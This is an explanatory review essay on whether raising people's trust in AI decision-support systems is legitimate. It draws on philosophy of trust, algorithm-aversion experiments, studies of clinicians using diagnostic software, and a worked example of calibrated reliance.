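# Is raising trust in AI systems a legitimate design goal, and when does it become manipulation?

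## What trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean for an AI system

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study trust in artificial intelligence, and much of their work concerns situations like that of a doctor examining a chest scan. Software has marked a small spot in the left lung and put the chance of cancer at 80 per cent. The doctor has to decide whether to send the patient for a biopsy, but she cannot check how the software arrived at its number.

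Her *trust* is an attitude. She accepts that the software could mislead her, with bad results for her and worse ones for the patient, and she believes that it will do what she expects of it. Her *reliance* is what she does. If she orders the biopsy because of the 80 per cent, she relies on the software, whatever she feels about it. *Trustworthiness* means the properties of the software, and of the people who run it, that make trust in it deserved, such as how often it is right about patients like this one and whether the company tested it honestly. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use. The patient is an *affected person* because the decision is about him, though he will probably never see the software.

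*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology, draws much the same distinctions. It adds that engineers can build a reliable system but cannot program trust into it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever they happen to see. On the doctor's screen, that might be the exact-looking percentage, the tidy layout or the hospital's logo. Each is a *trust cue*, a feature people use to judge how far to trust a system, and it can be present whether or not the software works well.

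So the doctor's attitude and the software's merits can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | The software is trustworthy | The software is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor trusts it** | The hospital tested it on its own patients with good results, and she accepts its readings with confidence. | The developers trained it on scans from another type of machine and it misses tumours here, but the sales demonstration impressed her. |
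| **The doctor does not trust it** | It works well here, but she remembers a bad miss by an older program and ignores it. | She has read that the developers trained it on patients quite unlike hers, and she sets its readings aside. |

Even in the top left cell, where the doctor trusts good software, her trust might not be *warranted*, meaning caused by the software's trustworthiness. If she trusts it merely because it saves her time, she would keep trusting it if it got worse, whereas warranted trust would not continue. A designer who raises the doctor's trust without changing the software moves her from the bottom row to the top, which helps the patient if the software is trustworthy (the left column) but may kill him if it isn't (the right column).

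### Trusting and merely relying

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from other kinds of reliance by its dependence on people's good will. One of her examples is a local shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves. Customers with nowhere else to buy food may keep relying on other people after they stop trusting them. They count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, but can no longer count on other people's good will. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will.

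Trust and reliance differ in what happens when they fail. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not his good will. Many later philosophers turned this into the claim that every breach of trust is a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a paper on that tendency, points out that Baier's claim was weaker. She wrote that people who trust risk betrayal "or at least" being let down, and the two are different.

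She also analysed trust as entrusting: A trusts B with some valued thing C, and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. On this model, asking whether a doctor trusts a piece of software is incomplete without specifying what she trusts it with. The doctor may trust it to find spots on a lung but not want it involved in choosing the treatment.

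The scan-reading software has no good will toward the doctor, so when it misses a tumour, it lets her down roughly as Kant would have let down his neighbours by oversleeping. But if the company's managers knew that the software missed tumours in some groups of patients and sold it anyway, "betrayal" seems the right word. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) describes a "duality" in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. People can also rely on a tool without trusting its supplier, as when someone uses it every day because the job requires it but thinks poorly of the firm that made it.

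Some philosophers go further and hold that it is a mistake to talk of trusting a machine at all. People do talk that way, though. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Under the working definition given above, trust requires only accepted vulnerability and an expectation about what the system will do. Users need not think that the software means well, though some evidently do.

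### Misuse and disuse

Engineers saw this problem in practice when ships and factories were automated. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two failures the names still used for them. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly or biases their decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation. They found that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which often occur because the alarm's sensitivity was set without considering the base rate (how common the event it should detect is).

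A sensible user can come to ignore an accurate system. Suppose that the scan software catches 95 per cent of tumours and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of healthy scans, and that one scan in a hundred shows a tumour. Out of 10,000 scans, 100 show a tumour and the software flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 healthy scans, which is 495. About five in six of the 590 flags are therefore false. After months of mostly false flags, a doctor may well stop looking at any of them, including the 95 that mark real tumours.

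Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for designers and managers automating a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so part of the blame for what looks like a user's wrong attitude may lie with the deployer. A later chapter, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), examined the operator's choice. The causes it identified include operators not recognising that they can choose between the automated and the manual way, and misjudging how useful each would be. Neither cause is obviously a matter of trusting too much or too little.

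It helps to assess reliance on AI advice case by case. *Overreliance* is accepting an output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. *Appropriate reliance* is a demanding standard, because it means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. A doctor who accepts every reading from software that is right 95 times in 100 overrelies five times. Trusting the software slightly more or less will not help her much, because she needs some way to tell which five readings are wrong.

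### How researchers measure trust

The most common way to find out whether people trust a system is to ask them. Researchers may ask directly ("Do you trust ChatGPT?") or use a questionnaire with many items. A typical example is *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of explanations for Bayesian optimisation (a method computers use to choose which settings to try next). Participants rated statements on a questionnaire called Trust in Automation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers reversed the scores of the negatively worded items and added up all the scores. The total rose significantly once the system offered explanations.

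One of the subscales that rose was "propensity to trust", which is meant to measure a person's general tendency to trust before they encounter any particular system. If an explanation from one program can shift it, the answers may partly reflect a passing good impression. Everett and colleagues point out a related problem, which is that trust scales often mix questions about whether a system is reliable, which measure perceived trustworthiness, with questions about whether the person would depend on it. A widely used scale combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single score, though a system could have one of these qualities without the other.

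Researchers can instead observe what people do: whether they follow a system's output, hand a task over to it, or change their minds after its advice. If the doctor puts the chance of cancer at 40 per cent before seeing the software's estimate of 80 per cent, and at 60 per cent afterwards, she has moved half the distance towards the advice. Researchers can compare that fraction across people and systems. Some have also borrowed the trust game from economics, in which a player sends money to a partner, who decides how much to return. The game is a little odd with an AI as the partner, since the AI has no evident use for money. Behavioural measures can also be ambiguous, because, as Everett and colleagues note, other researchers describe the same shift towards advice as persuasion.

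The trust people report on questionnaires does not always match their behaviour. Some people say they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or because the risk seems too high in a particular case. Conversely, in a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, also a preprint, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. People can also follow a system because their employer insists on it, in which case their behaviour is hardly evidence of any attitude.

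Neither measure shows by itself whether people use a system well. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports an experiment in which, when the AI's predictions were wrong, people performed best in the conditions they trusted least. One experiment is limited evidence, but the point doesn't depend on it. If people accept advice more often, they may be accepting more right answers, more wrong ones, or more of both, and telling which requires checking the advice against the correct answers.

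### How raising trust became a goal

Increasing trust therefore looks like an odd aim without further conditions, but it became a stated aim in at least three places.

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports a common claim that a key motivation for XAI is to increase users' trust. It proposes expanding this claim to include making AI more trustworthy and increasing distrust of AI that does not deserve trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, reports that many studies assume explanations facilitate trust. The survey finds an emphasis on increasing trust even in an influential 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, which recognises that explanations help people see when not to trust a prediction but describes their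 general benefit as "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively". When Duenser and Douglas sorted 172 papers that discuss trust by the ethical principle involved, 108 fell under transparency and explainability, and many of those assumed that explaining a system would "build trust".

Companies had a plainer motive for building trust, which was to get people to use their products. *Want to build trust in your AI?*, Penny Collisson's design advice from Microsoft, says that "people won't use technology they don't trust" and describes how products win or lose users before they try them, when they first use them and as they keep using them. It also tells designers to set accurate expectations. A follow-up from Microsoft, *Why people may not trust your AI, and how to fix it* (Collisson, Hardiman and Miner, 2020), treats low trust as the problem to fix. It proposes measuring the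 "trustworthiness" of an experience by what users feel, think and do, including whether they come back. These are measures of trust and reliance, so a product could score well on all of them and still be wrong half the time.

Google's advice is less clear. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of its guidebook for designers, opens by calling explanations "critical for building trust", then says that users should not trust an AI product completely and need to know when to apply their own judgement. It also gives a commercial reason for being candid. A warning that a prediction could be wrong may lower trust in that prediction, but people may rely on the product more over time because it disappoints them less.

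In Europe, the goal of raising trust in AI was tied to industrial policy. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, call for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, which are demands on systems and their makers. The Commission's December 2018 draft was more explicit about the purpose. It said that an ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI" and so help Europe to compete. The Commission called its own paper on the guidelines *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The reasoning is that trustworthy systems lead to public trust, which leads to wider use. The first step is the weak point, because people may distrust a good system or trust a bad one.

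Everett and colleagues warn researchers against assuming that more trust is better. Decades earlier, Baier made the general point that exploitation and conspiracy also thrive on trust, and that destroying it can be a proper moral aim. But if a doctor ignores good software, her patients will be worse off unless someone persuades her to use it. When is raising people's trust in an AI system a legitimate aim, and when does it stop helping them rely on the system well and become manipulation, meaning influence that works by something other than giving them good reasons?

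## The case for raising trust

Suppose scan-reading software finds tumours more reliably than a doctor does, in patients like hers, but she distrusts it. Each correct reading she sets aside may delay a patient's treatment by months, and a designer who could prevent that probably should. The same reasoning applies to a bank's forecasts or a factory's maintenance alarms. When a system does better than the people who would otherwise decide, somebody loses money or health, and sometimes perhaps their life, each time those people reject a correct answer.

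The claim that machines can beat people at such judgements predates modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasts with statistical formulas, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour found that formulas outperformed people by 10 per cent on average. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite both reviews as reasons why people should usually prefer the formula.

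People who are free to overrule a better system tend to make its results worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Where the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by about half a standard deviation. Where the person was better, the pair did better than either alone, by slightly less than that. These figures support deferring to the AI only when it is the better of the two. Even then, taking the person out of the decision may be simpler than raising their trust, so defenders of raising trust need a reason to keep the person involved. In medicine they have one, because doctors remain responsible for what happens to their patients.

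### People who see an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues studied when people refuse better forecasts. In their first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They read a few facts about real business students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile at which each student had finished in the class. A statistical model also predicted these percentiles from the same facts.

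Before any money was at stake, some participants made 15 practice forecasts, some watched the model make 15, some did both, and a control group did neither. Those who practised or watched saw the true answer each time. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for the participants' own forecasts, but people who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

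The result held up when the researchers changed the task. In two other experiments, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and the human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's instead of their own. Across the experiments, 741 people saw both the model and the human make forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Yet the 741 as a group were less inclined to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. When the researchers counted only those who had seen the model do better, this drop in willingness to bet on it was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

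The drop in people's willingness to bet on the model after seeing it make mistakes was not always large. In the biggest experiment, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a forecast exactly right, 63 per cent bet on it if they had not seen its mistakes, compared with 55 per cent if they had.

Part of the trouble seems to be that people expect too much of a model at first. In the same experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only 6. Those who had watched it estimated about 15, which was still far too high. Their estimate was more accurate, yet they were less likely to make the choice that would have paid them best. That choice should have depended on how the model compared with the human alternative, but people judged the two unevenly. Watching the model err lowered their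 confidence in it in all four comparisons, while watching a human make larger errors lowered their confidence in the human in only one.

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015) measured what happens after people see an algorithm fail. Most of its participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose to use it. This is consistent with *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The 2015 paper is easy to misread as showing that people dislike algorithms in general, and Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite it as if it measured how often people use them.

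Larger reviews support this. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, finds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. MIT Sloan's summary gives forecasting a product's sales as one example. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) suggests that users who see a chatbot fail may keep using it but change how they do so, whereas users of a forecasting formula would drop it.

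If aversion varies so much with circumstances, designers can probably reduce it, which supports the case for raising trust, but they can't assume their own users have it.

### A little control over the forecast

The best-known remedy came from the same researchers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict real high-school students' scores on a maths test, again as percentiles. They told participants, truthfully, that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants could use the model only if they accepted all its forecasts unchanged. Others could alter either each forecast by up to ten percentiles or ten of the twenty forecasts by any amount.

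In a laboratory experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 32 per cent of participants chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, and about three-quarters did when they could. The next experiment reduced the permitted adjustment to test how much control people needed. Allowing a two-percentile adjustment made the model nearly as attractive as allowing a ten-percentile one.

| Task and participants | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could |
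|---|---|---|
| Maths scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any 10 of 20 forecasts) |
| Maths scores, 816 people online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any 10 of 20 forecasts) |

People who could move a forecast by up to ten percentiles moved it by only about five on average. In both maths experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors and earned more than people who could not, because fewer of them relied on their own guesses instead. In a third experiment, participants who had adjusted the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose an algorithm again.

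In the airline version, 77 per cent of participants who could overrule any ten forecasts chose the model, the highest share of any group, but they were about as inaccurate as participants who could not change it at all. Some of them made large, poor changes to its forecasts. A company that counted only how many people used its model would have judged this design the most successful.

It is also unclear whether the adjustable forecast works by raising trust. In the two maths experiments in the table, the researchers found no interesting differences between the groups in their confidence in the model or their estimates of its accuracy. People used the model more but did not clearly trust it more. Their opinion of it rose only in the third experiment, after a round of forecasting. This celebrated evidence for raising trust therefore mostly shows how to raise reliance, and a defender might do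 well to say that her goal was always reliance on good advice.

### Doctors who ignore good advice

Professionals have more at stake than students and online volunteers betting a few dollars, and they seem to be more stubborn. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, experts tended to discount even superior advice, while novices tended to follow even poor advice. Experienced radiologists, for instance, were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

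*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an online experiment in which dermatologists made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and could then change their diagnosis. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of them, about 10 per cent. In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487. Dermatologists therefore gained 139 right answers and lost 82 after seeing the advice, so it improved their accuracy very little. They also reported less trust in the AI than members of the public had in a similar study about paintings, which is some evidence that distrust was involved.

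*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors who look for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that changes the lining of the gullet. The AI helped them overall, but they disregarded its correct indications in nearly 16 per cent of cases. The paper suggests algorithm aversion among the experienced examiners. But it also reports that experts stayed more confident than non-experts whether the AI was right or wrong, so they may have thought highly of the software and still trusted their own judgment more.

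*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) used hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They must have seen the software err many times, yet they came to accept it more, which is the reverse of the laboratory result. Here too, individuals differed widely from the average, with some rejecting half of the flags and others accepting nearly all of them.

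Some of the early rejections were presumably mistakes. When radiologists overrode the AI and diagnosed a clot it had not found, 54 per cent of the later scans showed both agreeing within 30 days that there was none, although treatment can also clear a clot in that time. Patient mortality did not change over the rollout, but each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled, so the gain Goldsmith-Pinkham could measure was in the amount of work done.

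Economists have studied more closely why people fail to benefit from good advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, describes an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and failed to account for their overlap with what they already knew.

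How much weight a doctor should give to AI software depends on the overlap between its evidence and hers. Suppose she thinks a patient has a 10 per cent chance of cancer, or odds of 1 to 9. She then sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with cancer as in patients without it, which raises the chance to 50 per cent, or even odds. Next, the software reports evidence of the same strength. If it has found something new, she should multiply the odds by nine again, which brings the chance to 90 per cent. If it has detected the same shadow, she should stay at 50 per cent. A doctor who assumes the software's evidence is independent of her own will go to 90 per cent in both cases, and persuading her to give it more weight would make that mistake worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that extra information never harms the decisions of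 a perfectly rational person but can harm those of someone who neglects such overlaps.

So more trust might reduce the first of the radiologists' errors but worsen the second. Other obstacles to using AI have little to do with whether doctors believe it works. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatric care, physicians worried that the tools might be unreliable, but also that they might add to their workload or create legal trouble. A doctor who expects to be blamed for following bad advice may have a reason to ignore good advice, even if she thinks the software is excellent.

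### Trust as a condition of adoption

Governments and manufacturers argue more broadly that good systems benefit the public only if people trust them enough to use them. This argument is also behind the European Commission's guidelines. In *Trust in Clinical AI*, Browne, Bakker and colleagues apply it to hospitals. They observe that adoption has stayed limited even though the models keep improving, and they name trust as a critical challenge, along with poor design. Three of the five authors worked at Philips, which sells medical technology.

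Raising trust can do more than help sell AI systems, because people benefit from a good system only if they are willing to use it, just as a screening programme helps only those who come to be screened. One widely reported failure can put people off a whole class of systems, including good ones, and experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. A government that bought excellent diagnostic software without considering whether people would accept it might waste its money.

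But low trust may not be what is holding back adoption. Zehnle and colleagues note that billions of consumers use tools like ChatGPT every day, although experiments have often found consumers resistant to AI. Evidently many people will adopt a convenient product despite having reservations about it. *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, a survey of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia, found that 82 per cent said they trusted AI recommendations, though 64 per cent thought AI would always need human oversight. The survey is small and covers one country, and what doctors report may differ from what they do. Still, a campaign to persuade those doctors to trust AI would be aimed mostly at people who say they already do.

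The people an AI system affects often do not decide whether to adopt it. Patients do not choose the hospital's software, and borrowers do not choose the bank's. Their distrust threatens political support for the system, and they may have good reason for it. If a bank's software rejects someone as too risky when she would have repaid the loan, she has learned something true about how the system treats people like her.

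The adoption argument is strongest when it focuses on what would satisfy a sensible sceptic. Browne and colleagues report that pathologists wanted to know how much data developers had used to train a system and how varied it was. Some would not trust a system unless it had learned from the judgements of respected clinicians. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a tool for detecting a dangerous reaction to infection, met monthly with the leaders of the emergency department and trained the nurses who would use it. After a month of use, the team took feedback to a committee and changed the workflow. This work probably did raise trust, but it also gave staff chances to find faults in the tool. Browne and colleagues say that designers should keep trust matched to what a system can do instead of simply promoting it. They also mention that clinicians may trust an AI because they value the brand, and relying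 on that would raise adoption by as much in less time.

### What the argument takes for granted

The case for the doctor's software assumed that it was better than she was for patients like hers. In the forecasting experiments, the researchers could make sure the model was better, because they had the true answers and had given people and model the same information. A doctor has usually met the patient and may know things that the software doesn't. Software that is more accurate on average can also still be wrong often. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, the AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations in which doctors saw it. In 29 of those 51, or 57 per cent, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. Doctors who never saw the suggestions made the matching error in 19 of 47 such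 cases, or 40 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but it is consistent with the worry that wrong suggestions mislead doctors.

Doctors do not reliably catch such errors with experience, either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The treatment results showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but as the paper's subtitle puts it, physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions".

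Defenders can reply that an imperfect system can still be worth following. If the doctor can't tell which readings are wrong, she will do better by following all of them than by choosing among them, provided that the software is more accurate than she is. In the 2015 experiments, participants in every condition would have done better with the model, including those who had good reason to think it imperfect. This reply is sound wherever someone has compared the system with its users on cases like theirs. A designer who hasn't seen such a comparison is guessing that users would do better by following the system, and patients bear the risk if he is wrong.

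The argument also assumes that users reject good advice because they distrust it. The medical evidence makes that doubtful, since overconfidence, double counting, workload and fear of blame can all produce the same refusals. In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human but agreed with it just as often, so a designer who saw them hesitate might have tried to fix a distrust that only slowed them down. Defenders may argue that the cause of the refusals matters less than the remedy, because the adjustable forecast got people to use a better model whatever had been holding them back. But those people were choosing between a good model and their own poor guesses, and the same remedy would not help a doctor who is afraid of being sued.

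The remaining question is which means of raising trust are legitimate. Dietvorst and colleagues remark in the 2015 paper that people will be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see them err, as when the algorithm is out of sight, which it often is for patients in a doctor's office. They offer this as an optimistic observation and do not recommend hiding anything. A vendor might still decide to conceal a few failures, and could defend this on the grounds that it leads to more correct diagnoses. But people who never see errors can't notice when there are more of them. If an update ruined the software, a doctor might go on believing in it, because concealment had removed the one check that could show when trust was no longer justified.

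Designers can raise trust in a system without hiding its errors. In the adjustable-forecast experiments, the researchers told people how far off the model usually was, and most of those who could adjust its forecasts still used it. It remains unclear whether letting people adjust a forecast by two percentiles is an honest offer of control or a way of manipulating them into compliance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* investigates whether people who consider themselves experts accept more of a system's advice if it withholds advice in some cases. If the system withheld advice where it was likely to be wrong, they would have a better reason to accept the advice it did give.

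## The case for matching trust to reliability

Many researchers hold that designers should aim for accurate trust, meaning trust that matches a system's reliability. A doctor who knows that her scan-reading software does badly on patients with scarred lungs can ignore it for those patients and follow it for everyone else. Her patients probably do better than those of a colleague who believes every reading or one who has given up on the software. This view implies that designers should lower users' trust when it is too high, even if those users then use the product less.

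This view grew out of research on automation, and much of its vocabulary comes from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*. They call trust well *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. In one of their examples of overtrust, the pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft.

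Lee and See add two more standards, because trust can be right on average and still be of little use. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The doctor's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a program that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time. *Specificity* is how far trust depends on the particular function and moment. A doctor with highly specific trust might trust the software to find spots but not to measure them, and might trust it less in the week after the hospital replaces its scanner.

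Lee and See report some evidence that less suspicious people can do better by these standards. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for the others. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. If so, designers can't make users careful just by making them more wary.

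### Trust caused by trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* develops a stricter version of this view, starting with the idea that trust requires vulnerability. A loan officer who uses an AI's credit scores takes a risk, because an applicant with a good score may still default. She trusts the scores only if she thinks a default is possible and would be bad. If nothing depends on the answer, or she already knows it, accepting the AI's output is not trust. By this standard, experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not measure trust.

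The next stage is to specify what she trusts the AI to do, which the paper calls a *contract*, though it need not be a legal document. One contract might be that the scores are accurate, another that they do not discriminate by race, and a third that the system keeps applicants' data private. Each needs its own evidence. Equal performance across large groups of different races would support the second contract but not the third. The paper recommends that developers state their contracts openly, since users may otherwise assume one that the developer never meant to offer.

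Even a contract about accuracy can be complicated, because a model may be more accurate in some cases than in others. The paper imagines a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right only half the time, no better than a coin flip. If it is usually right about some applicants and usually wrong about others, and the loan officer can tell which are which, she can still trust it for the first group.

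The last stage concerns the cause of the officer's trust. Her trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A company with a large budget may produce both a handsome interface and a good model, so the two often go together. But if the officer trusts the model because of its interface, her trust is *unwarranted*, even if the model is excellent.

Under this definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a system, changing how trustworthy it really is, and measuring their trust again. A hospital could do this safely on old scans with known outcomes, by replacing the software with a version that misses more tumours. If the doctors' trust did not fall, their original trust was not warranted. According to the paper, though, methods for checking this are underdeveloped.

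The test measures whether trust responds to trustworthiness, but trust can do that and still be at the wrong level. A doctor who always overestimates the software by 15 percentage points would pass, since her estimate falls when the software gets worse. Trust can also be at the right level for the wrong reason. If a designer gives the software a soothing voice that happens to raise a wary doctor's trust to exactly what the software deserves, her trust is calibrated but unwarranted. The paper notes that some writers use "calibrated" for both ideas, but a designer who aimed only at the right level could use the voice and see nothing wrong with it.

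The paper concludes that "trust is only ethically desirable if it is warranted", because unwarranted trust gives people no assurance that the system will do what they expect. It adds that warranted distrust can be desirable too, since it lets people use an imperfect system despite its flaws. The claim about trust seems too strong if it is about results, because a patient whose doctor follows good software on account of its logo still gets the right diagnosis. But that patient was lucky, so the claim is more plausible as a statement of what designers should aim for.

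### What more trust does to accuracy

A worked example shows when more trust helps. A doctor working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases and the software in 80. Their errors are independent, so one being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. Multiplying the rates gives the following breakdown of the 100 cases.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right at first** | 56 | 14 |
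| **Doctor wrong at first** | 24 | 6 |

When both are right, she keeps the right answer, and when both are wrong, nothing saves her. The other 38 cases depend on how she responds to the advice. Let *a* be the share of the software's 24 useful corrections that she accepts, and *s* the share of its 14 harmful suggestions that she resists. Out of 100 cases, she ends up right in

56 + 24*a* + 14*s*.

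If the software is right in only 60 cases, the same multiplication gives 42 + 18*a* + 28*s*. The table compares five ways of responding.

| | *a* | *s* | Right answers, software right in 80 | Right answers, software right in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 0 | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Somewhat wary | 0.5 | 0.7 | 77.8 | 70.6 |
| After a campaign to raise trust | 0.9 | 0.2 | 80.4 | 63.8 |
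| Always follows the software | 1 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Tells good advice from bad fairly well | 0.8 | 0.8 | 86.4 | 78.8 |

With the better software, the campaign adds 2.6 right answers per hundred cases, which gives some support to raising trust. But the doctor then gets only 0.4 more right per hundred than the software does alone, so the hospital could have had nearly the same result without her. With the worse software, the same campaign reduces right answers by 6.8 per hundred. A doctor who can tell good advice from bad gets the most right answers with either software.

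The sum of *a* and *s* measures how well a doctor tells useful suggestions from harmful ones. If she could not tell them apart, she would accept both at the same rate, and *a* and *s* would add up to 1. The wary doctor's sum is 1.2 and the discriminating doctor's is 1.6. After the campaign, the wary doctor accepts more advice, but her sum falls to 1.1, so she discriminates slightly less well than before.

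This also shows that if software is right 80 per cent of the time, a doctor can't simply follow it in 80 per cent of their disagreements. If she chose those disagreements at random, she would be right in 78 cases out of 100, rather than the 80 she would get right by always following it. When the two disagree, the software is right in only 24 cases out of 38, or 63 per cent. She can use its overall accuracy to decide which of them to favour when she has nothing else to go on, but to do better than the software she needs some information about the case in front of her.

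The assumption of independent errors also matters. If the software were right in every case that the doctor was and in ten more, following it would never replace a right answer with a wrong one, and more trust could only help. Those are the best conditions for simply raising trust, and a hospital can check how close it is to them by comparing the doctor's errors with the software's.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

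Researchers have measures that match *a* and *s*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, traces them to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. *Relative AI reliance* corresponds to *a* and measures how often people switch to the right answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* corresponds to *s* and measures how often people keep the right answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong.

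Ten of the 22 studies used these ideas. Another ten used an older approach based only on the final answer, which counts every agreement with correct advice as appropriate reliance. That approach can overstate how well people use advice. The wary doctor in the example accepts only half of the useful corrections, but her final answer matches the software's in 68 of the 80 cases where it is right, or 85 per cent. In 56 of those cases, she had the right answer before she saw the advice.

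The newer measures also better explain the results for the dermatologists who rarely changed a wrong diagnosis when an AI gave them the right one. Their *a* of 0.10 and *s* of 0.86 add up to 0.96, so they showed no sign of telling the AI's good advice from its bad. Because its useful corrections outnumbered its harmful suggestions by more than two to one, trusting it more would have helped them, but knowing when to trust it would have helped them more.

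A design change can move *a* and *s* in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed features. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. A designer who measured only whether people accepted good advice would have missed this reduction. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain, and the reduction in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1 to 25 per cent.

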